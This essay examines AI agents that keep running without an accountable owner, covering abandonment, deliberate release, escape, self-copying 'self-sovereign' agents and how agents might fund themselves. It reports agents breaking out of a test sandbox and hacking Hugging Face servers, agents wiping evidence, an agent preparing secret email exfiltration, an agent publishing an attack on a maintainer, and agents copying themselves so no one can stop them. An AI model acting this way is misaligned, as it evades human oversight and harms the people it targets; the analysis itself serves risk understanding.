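# AI agents that keep themselves running after their operators are gone, and whether they are a separate risk from human misuse

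## What it means for an AI agent to run with no one in charge

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that takes many steps toward a goal, using tools such as a browser, code or payments. Ordinarily, a person or organisation, called the deployer, sets the agent to work, pays its bills and can stop it. A deployer who still directs the agent is usually called its operator. Some agents could keep running after this arrangement ends.

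Suppose a woman sets up an agent to trade cryptocurrency. She rents a server for it, puts $40,000 into a digital wallet whose key the agent holds, and tells it to grow the balance and pay its own bills from the wallet. Then she dies, and her family does not know that the agent exists. Nothing in its instructions depends on her being alive, so it will keep trading for as long as the balance covers the bills. Months later it may find a profitable but illegal strategy, such as posting false rumours about a coin before selling it. If a criminal used the same software to commit the same fraud, the police could look for the criminal, but in this case nobody ordered the fraud or collects the proceeds.

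The trading agent is now an ownerless agent, meaning it is running but no person both directs it and is accountable for it. It is unclear whether such an agent poses a different kind of risk from a criminal using an AI tool, or the same risk without a person to hold responsible.

### What keeps an agent running

An agent needs a model, a machine, accounts and money. The model does the reasoning. Usually its developer, a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic, runs the model on its own computers, charges for each request and can refuse service. The alternative is an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run, so no company can switch it off remotely. The rest of the agent is an ordinary program that sends requests to the model and acts on the replies. This program runs on a machine that the deployer usually rents from a cloud host. The deployer also opens the accounts, often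 in a real name, and supplies the money.

*Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) calls the person who supplies an agent's machine, accounts and means of payment its sponsor. Today's agents typically depend on a sponsor, and the paper gives this as the reason people assume that a human is always in control.

A sponsor's death cuts off these supplies at different speeds. A credit card stops working once the bank hears of the death. A trading exchange that has checked the customer's identity can freeze her account. But Qu and colleagues point out that whoever holds the key to a cryptographic wallet controls it, with no link to a verified person. The wallet in the example would therefore keep paying. Qu and colleagues cite one model company's figure of about a dollar an hour for running an agent under certain configurations. At that rate, $40,000 lasts more than four years, even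 if the trading earns nothing.

Having no owner is different from having no supervision. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement. It ranks agents by the user's role, which may be operator (here, someone who directs the work at every step), collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. On this view, developers choose an agent's autonomy separately from its capability, so even a very capable agent can be required to ask before each action. While the woman lived, the trading agent's user was an observer. Her death removed that observer but didn't change the agent's code. The paper also allows the user to be another AI agent, since it defines a user as whoever issues the first request. A chain of agents could therefore have a user at every link and no living person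 at the top.

### Misuse, abandonment, release and escape

Misuse is harm that a person intentionally causes with an AI system. If the woman is alive and tells the agent to spread false rumours and sell as the price rises, that is misuse. She directs the agent and is responsible for what it does. She can also turn it off, so an investigator who wants it stopped needs to find her.

An abandoned agent is an ownerless agent whose deployer has stopped attending to it, disclaimed it or ceased to exist. Examples include the dead woman's agent, the agent of a trader who loses interest and forgets the server, and the agent of a trading firm that goes bankrupt with its software still running. In each case, the agent may be running alone without anyone having wanted it to.

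The deployer of a released agent wants no one to be in charge of it. She gives the agent the only copy of the wallet key, deletes her own passwords and leaves it running. She might do this as an experiment, out of conviction or to cause harm. If she means harm, release and misuse overlap, because she intends the damage even though she won't direct it.

An escaped agent runs outside the control of a developer or deployer who did not intend this. Suppose the woman is alive and attentive, and has told the agent to keep trading through server failures, so it rents a second server and installs a copy of itself there. When she notices a loss, she shuts down the server she knows about, but the copy keeps trading. She can no longer direct it, though she may still be held responsible for what it does.

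An agent can move from one of these conditions to another. If a fraudster goes to prison while his agent keeps sending invoices, misuse has become abandonment, though the victims would notice no difference. An abandoned agent can also come back under someone's control, for example if the dead woman's executor finds the server password.

Lawyers have begun to define when an AI system counts as abandoned. *Python Hunting* (Stone and Stone, 2025) compares abandoned AI-driven machines with the Burmese pythons that now breed in the Florida Everglades, which pet owners and breeders probably released, leaving nobody to sue. It would treat a functioning AI system as abandoned if its last registered owner, whether a person, company or government, disclaims it, or if it is "no longer shown to be within the dominion or control" of that owner. A system is functioning if it can still make decisions that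 affect the natural world, and the paper would presume that it can unless someone proves otherwise.

Stone and Stone had physical robots in mind. Their example is a self-driving taxi that buys its own power with its fares and roams the streets after its last owner has gone. The definition fits the trading agent fairly well. A dead woman cannot disclaim the agent, but it meets the second condition because nobody can show control of it, for instance by giving an order that it obeys. That condition is broad. It would also cover an agent that escaped from an owner who is trying to get it back, and one that its owner released on purpose. The definition also presupposes a register of owners, which Stone and Stone propose creating. If a deployer put an agent online anonymously, a regulator would have no last registered owner to ask.

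### Self-sovereign agents

The legal definition looks at the owner. Qu and colleagues start from the agent and ask what it would have to be able to do in order to manage without one. A self-sovereign agent, in their definition, is a persistent AI system that sustains its own operation by acquiring and allocating resources, and that plans, decides and acts through digital interfaces without ongoing human participation. It has four properties:

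- **Operational independence:** it performs tasks, such as running programs and dealing with online services, without real-time human oversight.
- **Resource autonomy:** it obtains, manages and spends enough money, computing credit or paid services to keep itself going without a fixed human sponsor.
- **Persistence:** it can move, copy or restart itself across different computing infrastructures, so that no single party can easily shut it down.
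- **Adaptive capability:** it changes its behaviour, strategies or tools to keep performing when its environment changes.

The paper describes four levels leading to an AI agent that runs with no one in charge. The most useful difference between them is what it takes to switch the agent off.

At Level 1 the agent can browse, write code and carry out long tasks, but a sponsor provides everything it runs on. Someone can easily shut it down by stopping the program or revoking its credentials.

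A Level 2 agent holds and spends its own funds, and its expected revenue at least covers its running costs, so cancelling the sponsor's card no longer stops it. But it still depends on one particular host, or on an account that required somebody's identity, and whoever runs that host can shut it down however much money it has. The dead woman's agent falls just short of this level because it pays its running costs from her savings. It would reach Level 2 only when its trading profits covered those costs.

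Level 3 begins when the agent can order new machines through a cloud provider's automated interface, pass on its keys, policies and memory, and resume work there without human help. Qu and colleagues describe this as a lineage of disposable instances. Deleting one copy leaves any others running, so hosts would have to remove copies faster than new ones appear to end the lineage. A single company could do that only if every copy were on its own machines.

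At Level 4 the agent also revises its own strategies, tools and code, tests the revisions, and undoes those that make things worse, so a block that worked last month may fail. The paper offers no off switch for this level and says that no single administrative domain directs or controls such an agent. If so, hosts, model suppliers and payment services would have to act together to stop it, and quickly enough to keep up with its changes.

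These levels measure how hard an agent is to stop, not whether it has an owner. A Level 4 agent could have a living developer who takes a cut of its income, and Qu and colleagues expect such arrangements to come first because they are profitable. The trading agent can have no owner and still be so fragile that one email to the right server company would shut it down. The worrying case is an agent that has no owner and is also hard to stop.

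The analysis covers only agents that pursue objectives their developers gave them, such as long-term survival or steady revenue, and that do not rewrite those objectives. It assumes no self-awareness, and the definition does not require an agent to turn against anyone. Such an agent keeps running after its developer's death because the developer asked it to.

Qu and colleagues call self-sovereign agents "a near-term possibility" and note "the current absence of fully self-sovereign agents". They name partial examples, such as Truth Terminal, a chatbot that manages a social-media account and a cryptocurrency wallet, and Spore.fun, a project in which agents reproduce and compete in a shared environment. Most systems of this type fund themselves by issuing novelty coins and would struggle if a platform changed its rules.

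The argument for "near-term" is that wallets, automated cloud ordering, paid online work and self-updating software all exist already, so a system that combines them cannot be far off. This is a reasonable argument for taking the idea seriously, but it is a poor basis for predicting a date, because every part would have to work unattended, at the same time, for months. The same paper reports that small errors pile up over long tasks and that attempts at self-improvement often break things that used to work. It came out in April 2026, before agents showed that summer that they could at least get out of the environments their developers had put them in.

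### What had happened by December 2026

*Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 9 October 2026) distinguishes four things that news reports tend to conflate. Breaking in means gaining unauthorised access to someone's systems, by technical means or by trickery, as human hackers do. Breaking out means leaving the confined environment in which a developer was running the system. Full escape would leave the system running where its developer could not reach it. In insider infiltration, the system would work against an organisation from within. Sourbut thinks the first two have happened and the other two "remain hypothetical but perhaps nearby".

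Both of the types that have happened occurred in a single incident. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills in an environment meant to keep them off the internet. According to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*, the agents got round those controls, used exposed credentials and other weaknesses to run code on dozens of servers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and gained full administrative access to one of them. The intrusion lasted from 11 to 13 July. OpenAI detected unusual activity on 19 July and disclosed its part two days later. For about a week, the company did not know what its agents had done. Unlike the dead trader, it was still there to investigate and answer for them.

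Some commentators think that even the word "rogue" is an overstatement. A scholar of technology law, in Homeland Security Newswire's *The ‘War Games’ Problem*, objects that it makes the agents sound as if they were beyond their makers' control, when in fact the companies had failed to specify limits and the software pursued its objective by every means left open to it. Fortune (2026) quotes a similar remark about Anthropic's agents, that they were only doing what people had told them to do. That is hard to accept as a general account, because the same article reports that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, found agents running on Anthropic's Mythos model creating fake profiles, attacking service providers and then wiping the evidence. Still, the scholar's objection is sound in one respect, since each of these agents had a company behind it with the power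 to set limits. An abandoned agent has no such company, so its limits would have to be in place before the owner disappears.

Sourbut's claim about full escape appears to hold as of early December. In *“The AI Escaped” Is Four Different Stories*, published on 30 November, Miner (2026) sorts the year's headlines into a breakout from containment, a set of badly configured tests, a flaw in how one program trusted another, and a controlled study with a decoy. None of the four involves a system that kept running beyond its developer's reach. The most alarming public statement on the subject is a forecast by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who wrote in September that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers. When outages hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the US aviation regulator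 in November, a cabinet secretary passed on a contact's guess that superintelligence might be to blame. The explanations IBTimes UK lists are a network-capacity problem, a software bug and a router installation.

It is less clear whether insider infiltration has happened. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told a conference in November that the agents that broke into Hugging Face then "came back and took control of a large part of OpenAI as well", according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. If that is accurate, something close to the fourth type had already occurred in July. But Sourbut used the same attack as his running example and did not count it as infiltration, so he and Russell may disagree more about the label than about the events. On 18 November, OpenAI disclosed a second case, in which one of its agents had written scripts to copy outgoing email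 secretly to an unauthorised recipient but never ran them.

The absence of recorded full escapes is limited evidence. In *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (3 December 2026), Verma argues that the ability to detect a loss of control has fallen behind what agents can do. Abandonment is even harder to spot because it fits none of Sourbut's four types. The dead woman's agent does not break into or out of any system. In September, a United Nations scientific panel described lost control as a situation in which humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop a system. Her agent does not meet that description either, because her executor could stop it in a minute if someone told him it was there.

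## How agents come to be abandoned, released or escaped

The dead woman's trading agent is hypothetical, but people have left real agents running with little supervision, tried to put them beyond anyone's control, and lost control of them for a time. In each of these cases, someone could still stop the agent or take responsibility for it. How close each agent came to having no such person depends on who still had access to its machine, model and money.

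### Neglect

In February 2026 a GitHub account called crabby-rathbun proposed a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, one of the library's maintainers, closed the proposal. Willison (2026) reported on his blog that the account, which appeared to belong to an AI agent, replied with a link to a post it had written accusing Shambaugh of prejudice.

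The agent's operator came forward anonymously six days later. *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (AI Incident Database, 2026) includes their statement, with Shambaugh's commentary. The operator had set the agent up as a "social experiment" to see whether it could contribute to scientific software. It ran on OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects a language model to memory, tools and messaging services, and it had its own virtual machine and accounts. The operator told it to schedule its own reminders for almost everything, including finding projects, proposing fixes and answering comments, and to keep a blog so they could read what it was doing. When it reported a comment on its work, the operator usually replied, "you respond, dont ask me". The operator says they neither ordered the attack on Shambaugh nor read it before it went up. They left the agent running for six more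 days and did not explain why.

The operator's statement is anonymous, so nobody can check it. Shambaugh puts the odds at 75 per cent that the agent wrote and published the post without instruction or approval, 20 per cent that the operator directed or approved it, and 5 per cent that a human was posing as an AI. The agent's code request, attack and apology all fell within one 59-hour stretch of activity, and posts of about a thousand words followed one another too quickly for a person to have researched and written them. The agent took its combative personality from a file that included the line "Don't stand down". Shambaugh thinks the operator wrote some of this file, but the agent could edit it too. The operator claims not to know when that line appeared and, if that is true, could not say who wrote it.

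The agent had an operator who read its messages and could shut it down. Shambaugh asked for it to be shut down, and the GitHub account became inactive. But for six days outsiders could not tell whether anyone was in charge. The operator had also switched between several companies' models so that no single company could see everything the agent did. If the operator had died the day after the post appeared, the agent might have carried on in much the same way, and neither Shambaugh nor the model companies would have noticed.

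A more typical agent might have stalled. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, February 2026) describes six OpenClaw agents, each with an owner and a machine that ran around the clock, that twenty researchers tried to break over two weeks. OpenClaw agents can act without a message from a person. A "heartbeat" wakes them every thirty minutes to work through a checklist, and scheduled jobs run at set times. Both would continue after an owner left, as long as the machine and the model were still paid for. But the agents rarely used either feature to pursue a goal. They usually asked their owners for detailed instructions, even when an owner had told them to act on their own.

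An abandoned agent of this kind would mostly start up, find nothing on its list and go back to waiting. The matplotlib agent was different because its operator had told it to schedule its own work and stop asking. The study may understate how active such agents can be, because scheduled jobs often failed to run until a software update on 10 February. The study was designed to find weaknesses, not to measure how common they are.

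An agent that does keep working can cause trouble by following an old instruction. When the researchers told one to check its email and respond when appropriate, it answered the same messages repeatedly because nobody had told it when to stop. Fixing this took several days of revising the instructions. If the owner had gone, the agent would have kept replying until the money ran out or the mail provider intervened.

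Shapira and colleagues also found agents that obeyed people other than their owners. One researcher persuaded another person's agent to keep a secret and then to delete the email that contained it. The agent had no tool for deleting a single email, so with the researcher's approval it reset its whole email account and lost access to its mail. Its owner was available to repair the damage. An abandoned agent with the same weakness might not stay undirected for long, because a stranger could start giving it orders.

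Companies can neglect agents too. Suppose an analyst sets up an agent to chase late payments and then changes jobs. The company keeps paying for the agent by card, and the agent keeps sending letters to customers, but none of her former colleagues knows it exists. This case is less serious than the dead woman's because the company still owns the agent and would have to answer for it.

Programs much simpler than AI agents have gone wrong while their owners were not watching. In the podcast *Jonathan Zittrain on Controlling AI Agents* (Zittrain, Frazier and Patja, 2024), Zittrain, who teaches at Harvard Law School, describes two Amazon booksellers who seemed to be setting prices automatically for the same used book. One appeared to price its copy 1 per cent below the other's, while the other charged about 30 per cent more than the first. Each rule makes sense by itself, but together they raise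 the price by almost 29 per cent a round, enough to take a $20 book past $2 million in fewer than fifty rounds. The more expensive copy was listed at about $2.4 million when an outsider noticed it. Both sellers were presumably still in business and easy for Amazon to contact, and neither meant any harm.

### Release

A builder who wants to release an agent has to give up every means of stopping it. In the two best-known attempts, both from the cryptocurrency world, the builders kept some means of stopping their agents.

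The artist Andy Ayrey created Truth Terminal, a chatbot that began posting on Twitter in June 2024, as performance art. According to *Trustless Autonomy* (Hu, Liu and Rong, 2025), it asked for money and received $50,000 in Bitcoin from the investor Marc Andreessen. Its fans then launched a novelty coin called GOAT, whose total value peaked at $1 billion in December 2024, and the chatbot ended up controlling tokens worth millions of dollars. *Spore in the Wild* (Hu and Rong, 2025) instead attributes the coin to Truth Terminal itself. If the fans launched it, the agent could become rich without running a business, just by attracting attention from people who wanted to bet on it.

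Hu and colleagues say that Truth Terminal manages its own wallet. But they also report that Ayrey, its publicly known creator, considered setting up a charitable trust to hold its assets, with a board of trustees to guide its development. The plan suggests that he, or someone working with him, kept practical control of the money, since he could hardly transfer assets he couldn't reach.

Marvin Tong and a team at Phala Network tried harder to keep people out when, in December 2024, they launched Spore.fun, an experiment in artificial evolution. Phala rents out computing inside trusted execution environments, sealed areas of a processor whose contents even the machine's owner cannot read or alter. Each agent kept its wallet key and created its own social-media login inside such an environment, so in principle no person ever held either.

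Every agent began by issuing a novelty coin and paid its computing fees from the proceeds. If the coin's total value reached $500,000, the agent could create copies of itself with slightly altered settings. If the coin did not reach that value within a set period, such as fourteen days, the agent had to shut itself down and transfer its remaining money to a common fund.

Hu and Rong followed the experiment for four months. They collected 17,214 posts by the original agent, traced its family's transactions and interviewed two of the developers. The original agent had thirteen descendants over four generations. By 18 May 2025 all of them were gone, while the original had $114,072 in its wallet. Qu and colleagues cite a cost of a dollar an hour for running some agents. At that rate, the wallet would last thirteen years if its contents held their value.

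The founders wanted only AI to create AI, and people only to watch, trade and vote, but the developers kept intervening. Traders and automated programs known as snipers bought up each new coin the moment it appeared, leaving little for ordinary buyers, so the team wrote new launch procedures to protect later generations.

Sealing the keys away may have stopped the developers from taking an agent's money, but they could still shut the agent down. One developer told Hu and colleagues that if an agent's market value fell for two weeks, the server stopped running it. Hu and Rong add that the developers could terminate any agent at will. X, formerly Twitter, could do nearly as much damage by suspending an agent's account, and it required accounts that used its developer tools to have a verified phone number.

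*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the field, describes more recent projects that make similar promises. Developers of "agentic wallets" and payment systems claim that a crypto wallet makes an agent autonomous because the agent can then earn, spend and survive by itself. The survey rejects this claim because a wallet provides neither intelligence autonomy nor execution autonomy. Intelligence autonomy is the kind AI researchers usually mean, and modern agents already have a good deal of it. Execution autonomy means that a program keeps running and nobody can interfere with it. An agent on an ordinary server lacks execution autonomy because an administrator can turn the server off.

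The supporting technology is also young. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026), another survey, counts thirteen proposed standards aimed directly at AI agents on Ethereum, a widely used blockchain, and only two are final. An agent with one of these wallets can pay its bills, but it still needs someone to agree to host it.

### Why a builder would give up control

Qu and colleagues give two reasons why builders might release an agent, even though most want to make money and an agent they cannot control may stop earning it for them. First, they argue that the main dangers to a working agent come from platforms, which suspend accounts, limit requests and change their rules. An agent that depends less on any single platform should therefore survive longer and earn more. Second, some builders are not after profit and may release an agent as an open-ended experiment, much as other people launched Bitcoin, the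 World Wide Web and the free-software project GNU.

The reply about platforms proves less than it needs to. It gives a builder a reason to want an agent that no platform can stop, but she can have that and still keep control herself. The paper's own account of how she might share money with an agent's copies makes this clear:

- **Shared wallet:** the builder and all the copies use the same funds, so she can profit from them and can also starve them by withdrawing the money.
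- **Two wallets:** each copy keeps what it needs to operate and pays part of any surplus into a wallet that it shares with the builder.
- **Independent wallets:** each copy keeps everything, and the builder has neither income nor control.

Of the three arrangements, only giving the agent an independent wallet counts as releasing it, and this is the worst choice for a builder who wants an income. Under the other two, the agent may be hard to shut down, but someone still collects its earnings, and an investigator could try to trace the money to that person.

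Interviews with builders suggest a better commercial reason for giving up control of an agent. Hu and colleagues interviewed thirteen people with experience of deploying decentralised agents (those that run on blockchains or in sealed hardware) and analysed ten recorded talks. The main motive they found was to gain trust, because people who put money into a crypto project worry that its founders will sell their holdings and disappear. One developer said that investors trust these agents because the "private keys are held by agents, not humans, so it won't be dumped". Another said that the only way to settle fears of a hidden back door was to run the agent in sealed hardware and prove each decision cryptographically. For these builders, giving up control is part of what they offer investors, and it may help them raise more money.

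Some also want an agent that will outlast the people around it. The creator of a blockchain social app told the researchers, "People come and go, but an agent can keep executing the policy." He was thinking of organisations whose members vote on how to spend a common fund. An agent could carry out their decisions without waiting for someone to sign. If every member left, the agent would go on spending according to the last vote.

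These motives explain giving up the wallet key better than giving up the off switch. An investor who fears theft might accept a switch that stops the agent without giving the founder its funds. Hu and colleagues think any kill switch defeats the purpose because it leaves a person in control, and a founder could indeed bet against the agent's coin and then turn the agent off. But the developers of Spore.fun added a switch, and people still bought the coins.

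The interviews also show how far the technology falls short of what its supporters want. One participant observed that the models and the logic connecting them do not run on the blockchain, and that the agents converse on ordinary platforms. A game developer said that an agent whose logic ran entirely on a blockchain would be hard to stop without pausing the whole network, but that most current agents stop working when someone cuts off their data or their access to a model. The sample is small, and the researchers found many participants through personal contacts, so the interviews are better evidence of what committed builders hope for than of how many agents are beyond anyone's control.

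Qu and colleagues' point about experiments has more support from actual cases. Truth Terminal began as art, Spore.fun as a test of artificial evolution, and the matplotlib agent as somebody's social experiment. Shambaugh guesses that the matplotlib agent's operator saw the story spreading and was too interested in the result to shut it down. Curiosity has already led people to leave agents alone for longer than they should have. It did not lead anyone in these three cases to make the agent impossible to stop, which takes more work and can't be undone.

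### Escape

An agent can escape even if its deployer has no such motive. But the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, and the Mythos agents whose attacks the UK's AI Security Institute reported, were working on tasks people had set, and anyone with a complaint could identify the company behind the model. OpenAI and Anthropic had failed to control what the agents did, which is serious but different from being unable to find or stop them.

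If an agent built on a commercial model copied its program to a machine its deployer did not know about, it would still depend on the company that supplies the model. It would have to switch to an open-weight model to end that dependence.

An agent that already runs on an open-weight model has no such tie, and its deployer may be one person with a rented server. Hu and colleagues cite research showing that a few hours of further training can remove all of an open-weight model's safety restrictions. A large laboratory will use its staff, logs and lawyers to look for an agent it has lost. The escape most likely to leave an agent without an owner may therefore be from a small deployer that gets no press attention.

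Programs were escaping their authors' control long before there were language models. Zittrain and colleagues discuss the worm that Robert Tappan Morris released in 1988, which spread between computers running Unix-compatible systems. Morris had not intended it to go so far, but it was almost everywhere before he knew it. Zittrain compares it to the enchanted broomsticks in the film *Fantasia*, which keep multiplying after the apprentice has lost control of them. The worm could keep running without a wallet because it used other people's computers without paying.

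The worm's author was alive, but Zittrain credits its removal to the people who ran the infected machines. In 1988 they were a small community, almost all of them network experts, and they could remove the worm fairly easily once they understood what was happening. The internet is now open to everyone, so an agent that spread the same way today would reach many machines whose owners would not know it was there.

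## How an agent could earn enough to pay for its own running

Unlike the Morris worm, an agent on a rented server needs money to keep running. Once nobody else pays for the server, the agent must earn money or spend its savings. The dead woman's agent has $40,000, so it could run for years without earning anything. An agent with less would have to start earning soon after its deployer disappeared.

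### Breaking even

Qu and colleagues describe an agent's finances as a loop. The agent does something people pay for, such as a freelance job, a batch of blog posts or a trade. The payment goes into a cryptographic wallet whose key the agent holds. The agent uses this money to keep running, paying for inference (the model's processing of each request), a server and any other services the work needs. It keeps what is left as a reserve against bad weeks and failed jobs, and looks for more work.

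The loop can continue without outside money if expected revenue over some period, such as a week, at least equals the cost of operating for that period:

E[R] ≥ C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry

R is the agent's total revenue, and E[R] is its expected value, the average over good and bad weeks. The five costs are:

- C_inf, inference: the agent's calls to a model, or the rent of graphics processors if it runs an open-weight model itself.
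- C_tool, tools: outside services that charge for use, such as a data feed.
- C_cloud, cloud: server rental and storage.
- C_tx, transactions: the fees for moving cryptocurrency.
- C_retry, retries: the inference and services that the agent wastes on attempts that fail.

Qu and colleagues report one figure for running costs and one for income, both second-hand and from different systems. The AI company MiniMax says its M2.5 model costs a dollar an hour to run, or $168 for a week of continuous use. A developer named Benavides wrote on LinkedIn that his agent had published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 within one week. An agent with that cost and that income would make a profit of $32 a week. If hosting, fees and failed attempts added 20 per cent to its costs, it would spend $201.60 and lose $1.60.

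The example could easily overstate or understate the agent's profit. The income figure comes from one man's account of a single week, and the next 2,000 posts might earn less than the first 2,000. But the agent may not need to run day and night. If it could write the posts in 40 hours and switch the model off for the rest of the week, it would pay $40 and keep $160.

An agent whose income covers its costs on average can still run out of money, so it needs a reserve. Suppose the $200 a week is an average that comes from a one in four chance each week of getting an $800 job. The agent starts with $1,000 and pays $168 in advance for each week. Five weeks without a job would leave it with $160, which is not enough for the sixth. The chance of getting no job in the first five weeks is 0.75 to the fifth power, or about 24 per cent.

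An agent with savings can keep going for a long time even if it earns less than it costs to run. If the dead woman's agent costs $168 a week to run and its trading covers half of that, $40,000 in savings will last about nine years. To cover the whole cost, it would have to make 22 per cent a year on that money, which few human traders manage for long. With $400,000, it would need only 2.2 per cent. Truth Terminal, which ended up controlling tokens worth millions of dollars, would need an even lower return, provided it could sell them.

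### Earning a living as a freelancer

Most agents will not start out rich, and freelance work is the source of income that researchers have measured best. The Remote Labor Index tests whether agents can complete projects that clients once paid freelancers to do. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, the test has 240 projects in 23 fields, including architecture, video animation and data analysis. The projects represent more than 6,000 hours of professional work and over $140,000 in pay. Scale AI, a data company that built the test with the non-profit Center for AI Safety, gives a median of about 11.5 hours and $200 per project. The average pay is about $583 because some projects pay far more than the rest.

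The main score, the automation rate, is the share of projects on which human evaluators judge the agent's work to be at least as good as what the professional delivered. The best agent scored 2.5 per cent when the test came out in October 2025. By July 2026 the record was 15.8 per cent, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. On 10 November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the ranking with 41.3 per cent, according to *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026) on the Dutch news site Welingelichte Kringen. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the same score, with 21.3 per cent for Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and 20.8 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. An agent that could not use Fable 5.2 would therefore have about half the success rate.

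An agent that supports itself through this work has to pay for its failed projects as well as its successful ones. The July results allow a rough estimate because the Center for AI Safety limited how much each model could spend on a project. The table below assumes that a client pays in full for work that matches the professional's and pays nothing for the rest.

| Model (July 2026) | Automation rate | Spending limit per project | Expected pay on a $200 project | Expected pay on a $583 project |
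|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | $50 | $13 | $37 |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | $50 | $17 | $48 |
| Fable 5 | 15.8% | $150 | $32 | $92 |

If each model spent up to its limit, all three would lose money even at the average price, although Opus 4.8 would come within $2 of breaking even. Fable 5.2's score of 41.3 per cent implies expected revenue of $83 on the $200 project and $241 on the $583 one. If Fable 5.2 spent as much as Fable 5 was allowed to, it would lose $67 on the smaller project but make $91 on the larger.

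These calculations probably overstate the cost of inference, because the Center for AI Safety chose limits that most projects would not reach. They leave out the platform's commission and the cost of finding clients. They also assume that an agent does equally well on cheap and expensive projects, which has some support because the models' success rate did not fall as the human working time rose. An agent that could choose its jobs might do best by taking the large ones.

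The test does not measure whether an agent can find those jobs. The researchers give the agent a brief, the client's files and up to 24 hours. Welingelichte Kringen points out that the test includes no conversations with clients and no assignments that run for months. In *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) make a similar objection to this test and two others like it. They expect agents with higher scores to be more useful in practice, but they think the tasks are too self-contained for a high score to mean that an agent could do a whole job.

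Later evidence from a workplace supports them. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from the work of Epoch AI, the research institute that published the study. None met the standard the institute expects of an employee. An agent may not need to meet that standard to pay for its own running, since many freelancers make a living without meeting it.

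An unattended agent would also have to know when its work was good enough to send. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge, a frontier agent that opened the files and decided whether a client would accept them. After its designers tuned it to match human evaluators, it agreed with them on earlier models. But it passed 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's projects, while the humans passed 6.25 per cent. For one of these projects, a bathroom redesign, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture from an image generator and a crude 3D model that did not match it. A client who opened the model would refuse to pay. An agent whose own checks are this lenient will send out a lot of work that earns nothing and be slow to learn which jobs to stop taking.

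### Keeping a shop

Running a business is harder than selling single pieces of work because a mistake in one week carries over into the next. Andon Labs, a company that tests agents, designed Vending-Bench in 2025 to measure how well models handle this. A model runs a simulated vending machine, starting with $500 and paying a $2 daily fee. It orders stock from suppliers by email, sets prices and collects the takings, and its score is what the business is worth at the end. The best model at the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored about $2,200 on average, and the one human who tried it scored $844.

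Some runs were much worse than the average. Every model had at least one in which it misread a delivery date, forgot an order or got sidetracked by something irrelevant, and it rarely recovered. An operator who saw this could restart the program, but an agent without an operator would have to notice the problem itself before its money ran out.

Anthropic and Andon Labs then had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a real shop in Project Vend, also in 2025. For about a month it sold snacks and drinks to staff in Anthropic's San Francisco office, with people restocking the shelves, and it lost money. It sold metal cubes, which a customer had requested as a joke, for less than it had paid for them. It gave discounts to employees who argued for them, did not accept an offer of $100 for a $15 pack of soft drinks, and for a while told customers to send payment to an account it had made up. In a second phase,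 which Anthropic described that December, newer models with better tools for tracking stock and customers mostly stopped losing money, though employees could still talk them into bad deals.

The models in these shops are now several generations old, so the losses are weak evidence of how a current model would do. The causes of the losses are more informative. Some of the improvement came from better bookkeeping, which any builder could add. The models' tendency to give in to customers is harder to fix, and strangers on the internet would have more reason to exploit it than Anthropic's staff did.

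Current models can at least plan a business. In November 2026, for One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, the blog's author asked Fable 5.2 to set up a company that would make $20,000 a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. The model screened 22 ideas and chose a newsletter telling equipment sellers which parks and water projects local governments were about to fund. It read public agendas from 201 cities and counties to write the first issues. The $20,000 target is about $385 a week, more than twice the $168 in the earlier example. But planning a newsletter and writing the first issues is the easier part of starting one, and nobody had yet had time to learn whether equipment sellers would pay for it.

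These tests measure revenue or success more carefully than what the model costs to run. In April 2026, Qu and colleagues wrote that one obstacle to judging whether agents can support themselves is that no thorough test measures both. The Remote Labor Index comes fairly close because its designers publish their spending limits, but it does not report profit.

### Cheaper models and cheaper work

Running costs are falling quickly, which should make it easier for agents to cover them. OpenAI claims that GPT-6.2 Astra, which it released in November, beat Fable 5.2 by 5.5 percentage points on a test of professional work at about 5 per cent of the cost per task. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) notes that the two scores cover slightly different tasks, because the ranking left out nine of Fable's 122. Even if the real saving is much smaller than OpenAI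 says, it could turn many of the losses in the table into profits.

But clients can use the cheaper models too. Someone who once paid a freelancer $200 for a poster can now ask a chatbot to make it, instead of hiring an agent that would send the same request to the same model and add a margin. The Chinese business site Huxiu's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026) reports that Upwork, one of the largest freelance platforms, told investors early in 2026 that AI was reducing contracts worth $500 or less. The median project in the Remote Labor Index is worth well under $500. In a count of more than 2.2 million Upwork listings from 2025, the number of projects fell in 11 of 12 categories, including by 32 per cent in writing and 20 per cent in translation. The number of entry-level projects fell by another 29.3 per cent in the first half of 2026.

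Work that involves AI is growing, but the evidence on what it pays is mixed. Upwork figures reported by Huxiu show 90 per cent more contracts for generative AI and creative production in early 2026 than a year before, with average pay per contract down 13 per cent. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with Upwork from November, finds larger budgets and more hours for AI-related projects. The two sources may cover different kinds of contract, and OpenAI has an interest in the more favourable result. According to Huxiu, the freelancers who have gained are those who can take responsibility for a complicated outcome, such as an experienced marketing consultant who used AI to serve twice as many clients while charging 20 per cent more an hour. An agent without an operator would struggle to offer that, because an unhappy client would have nobody to complain to.
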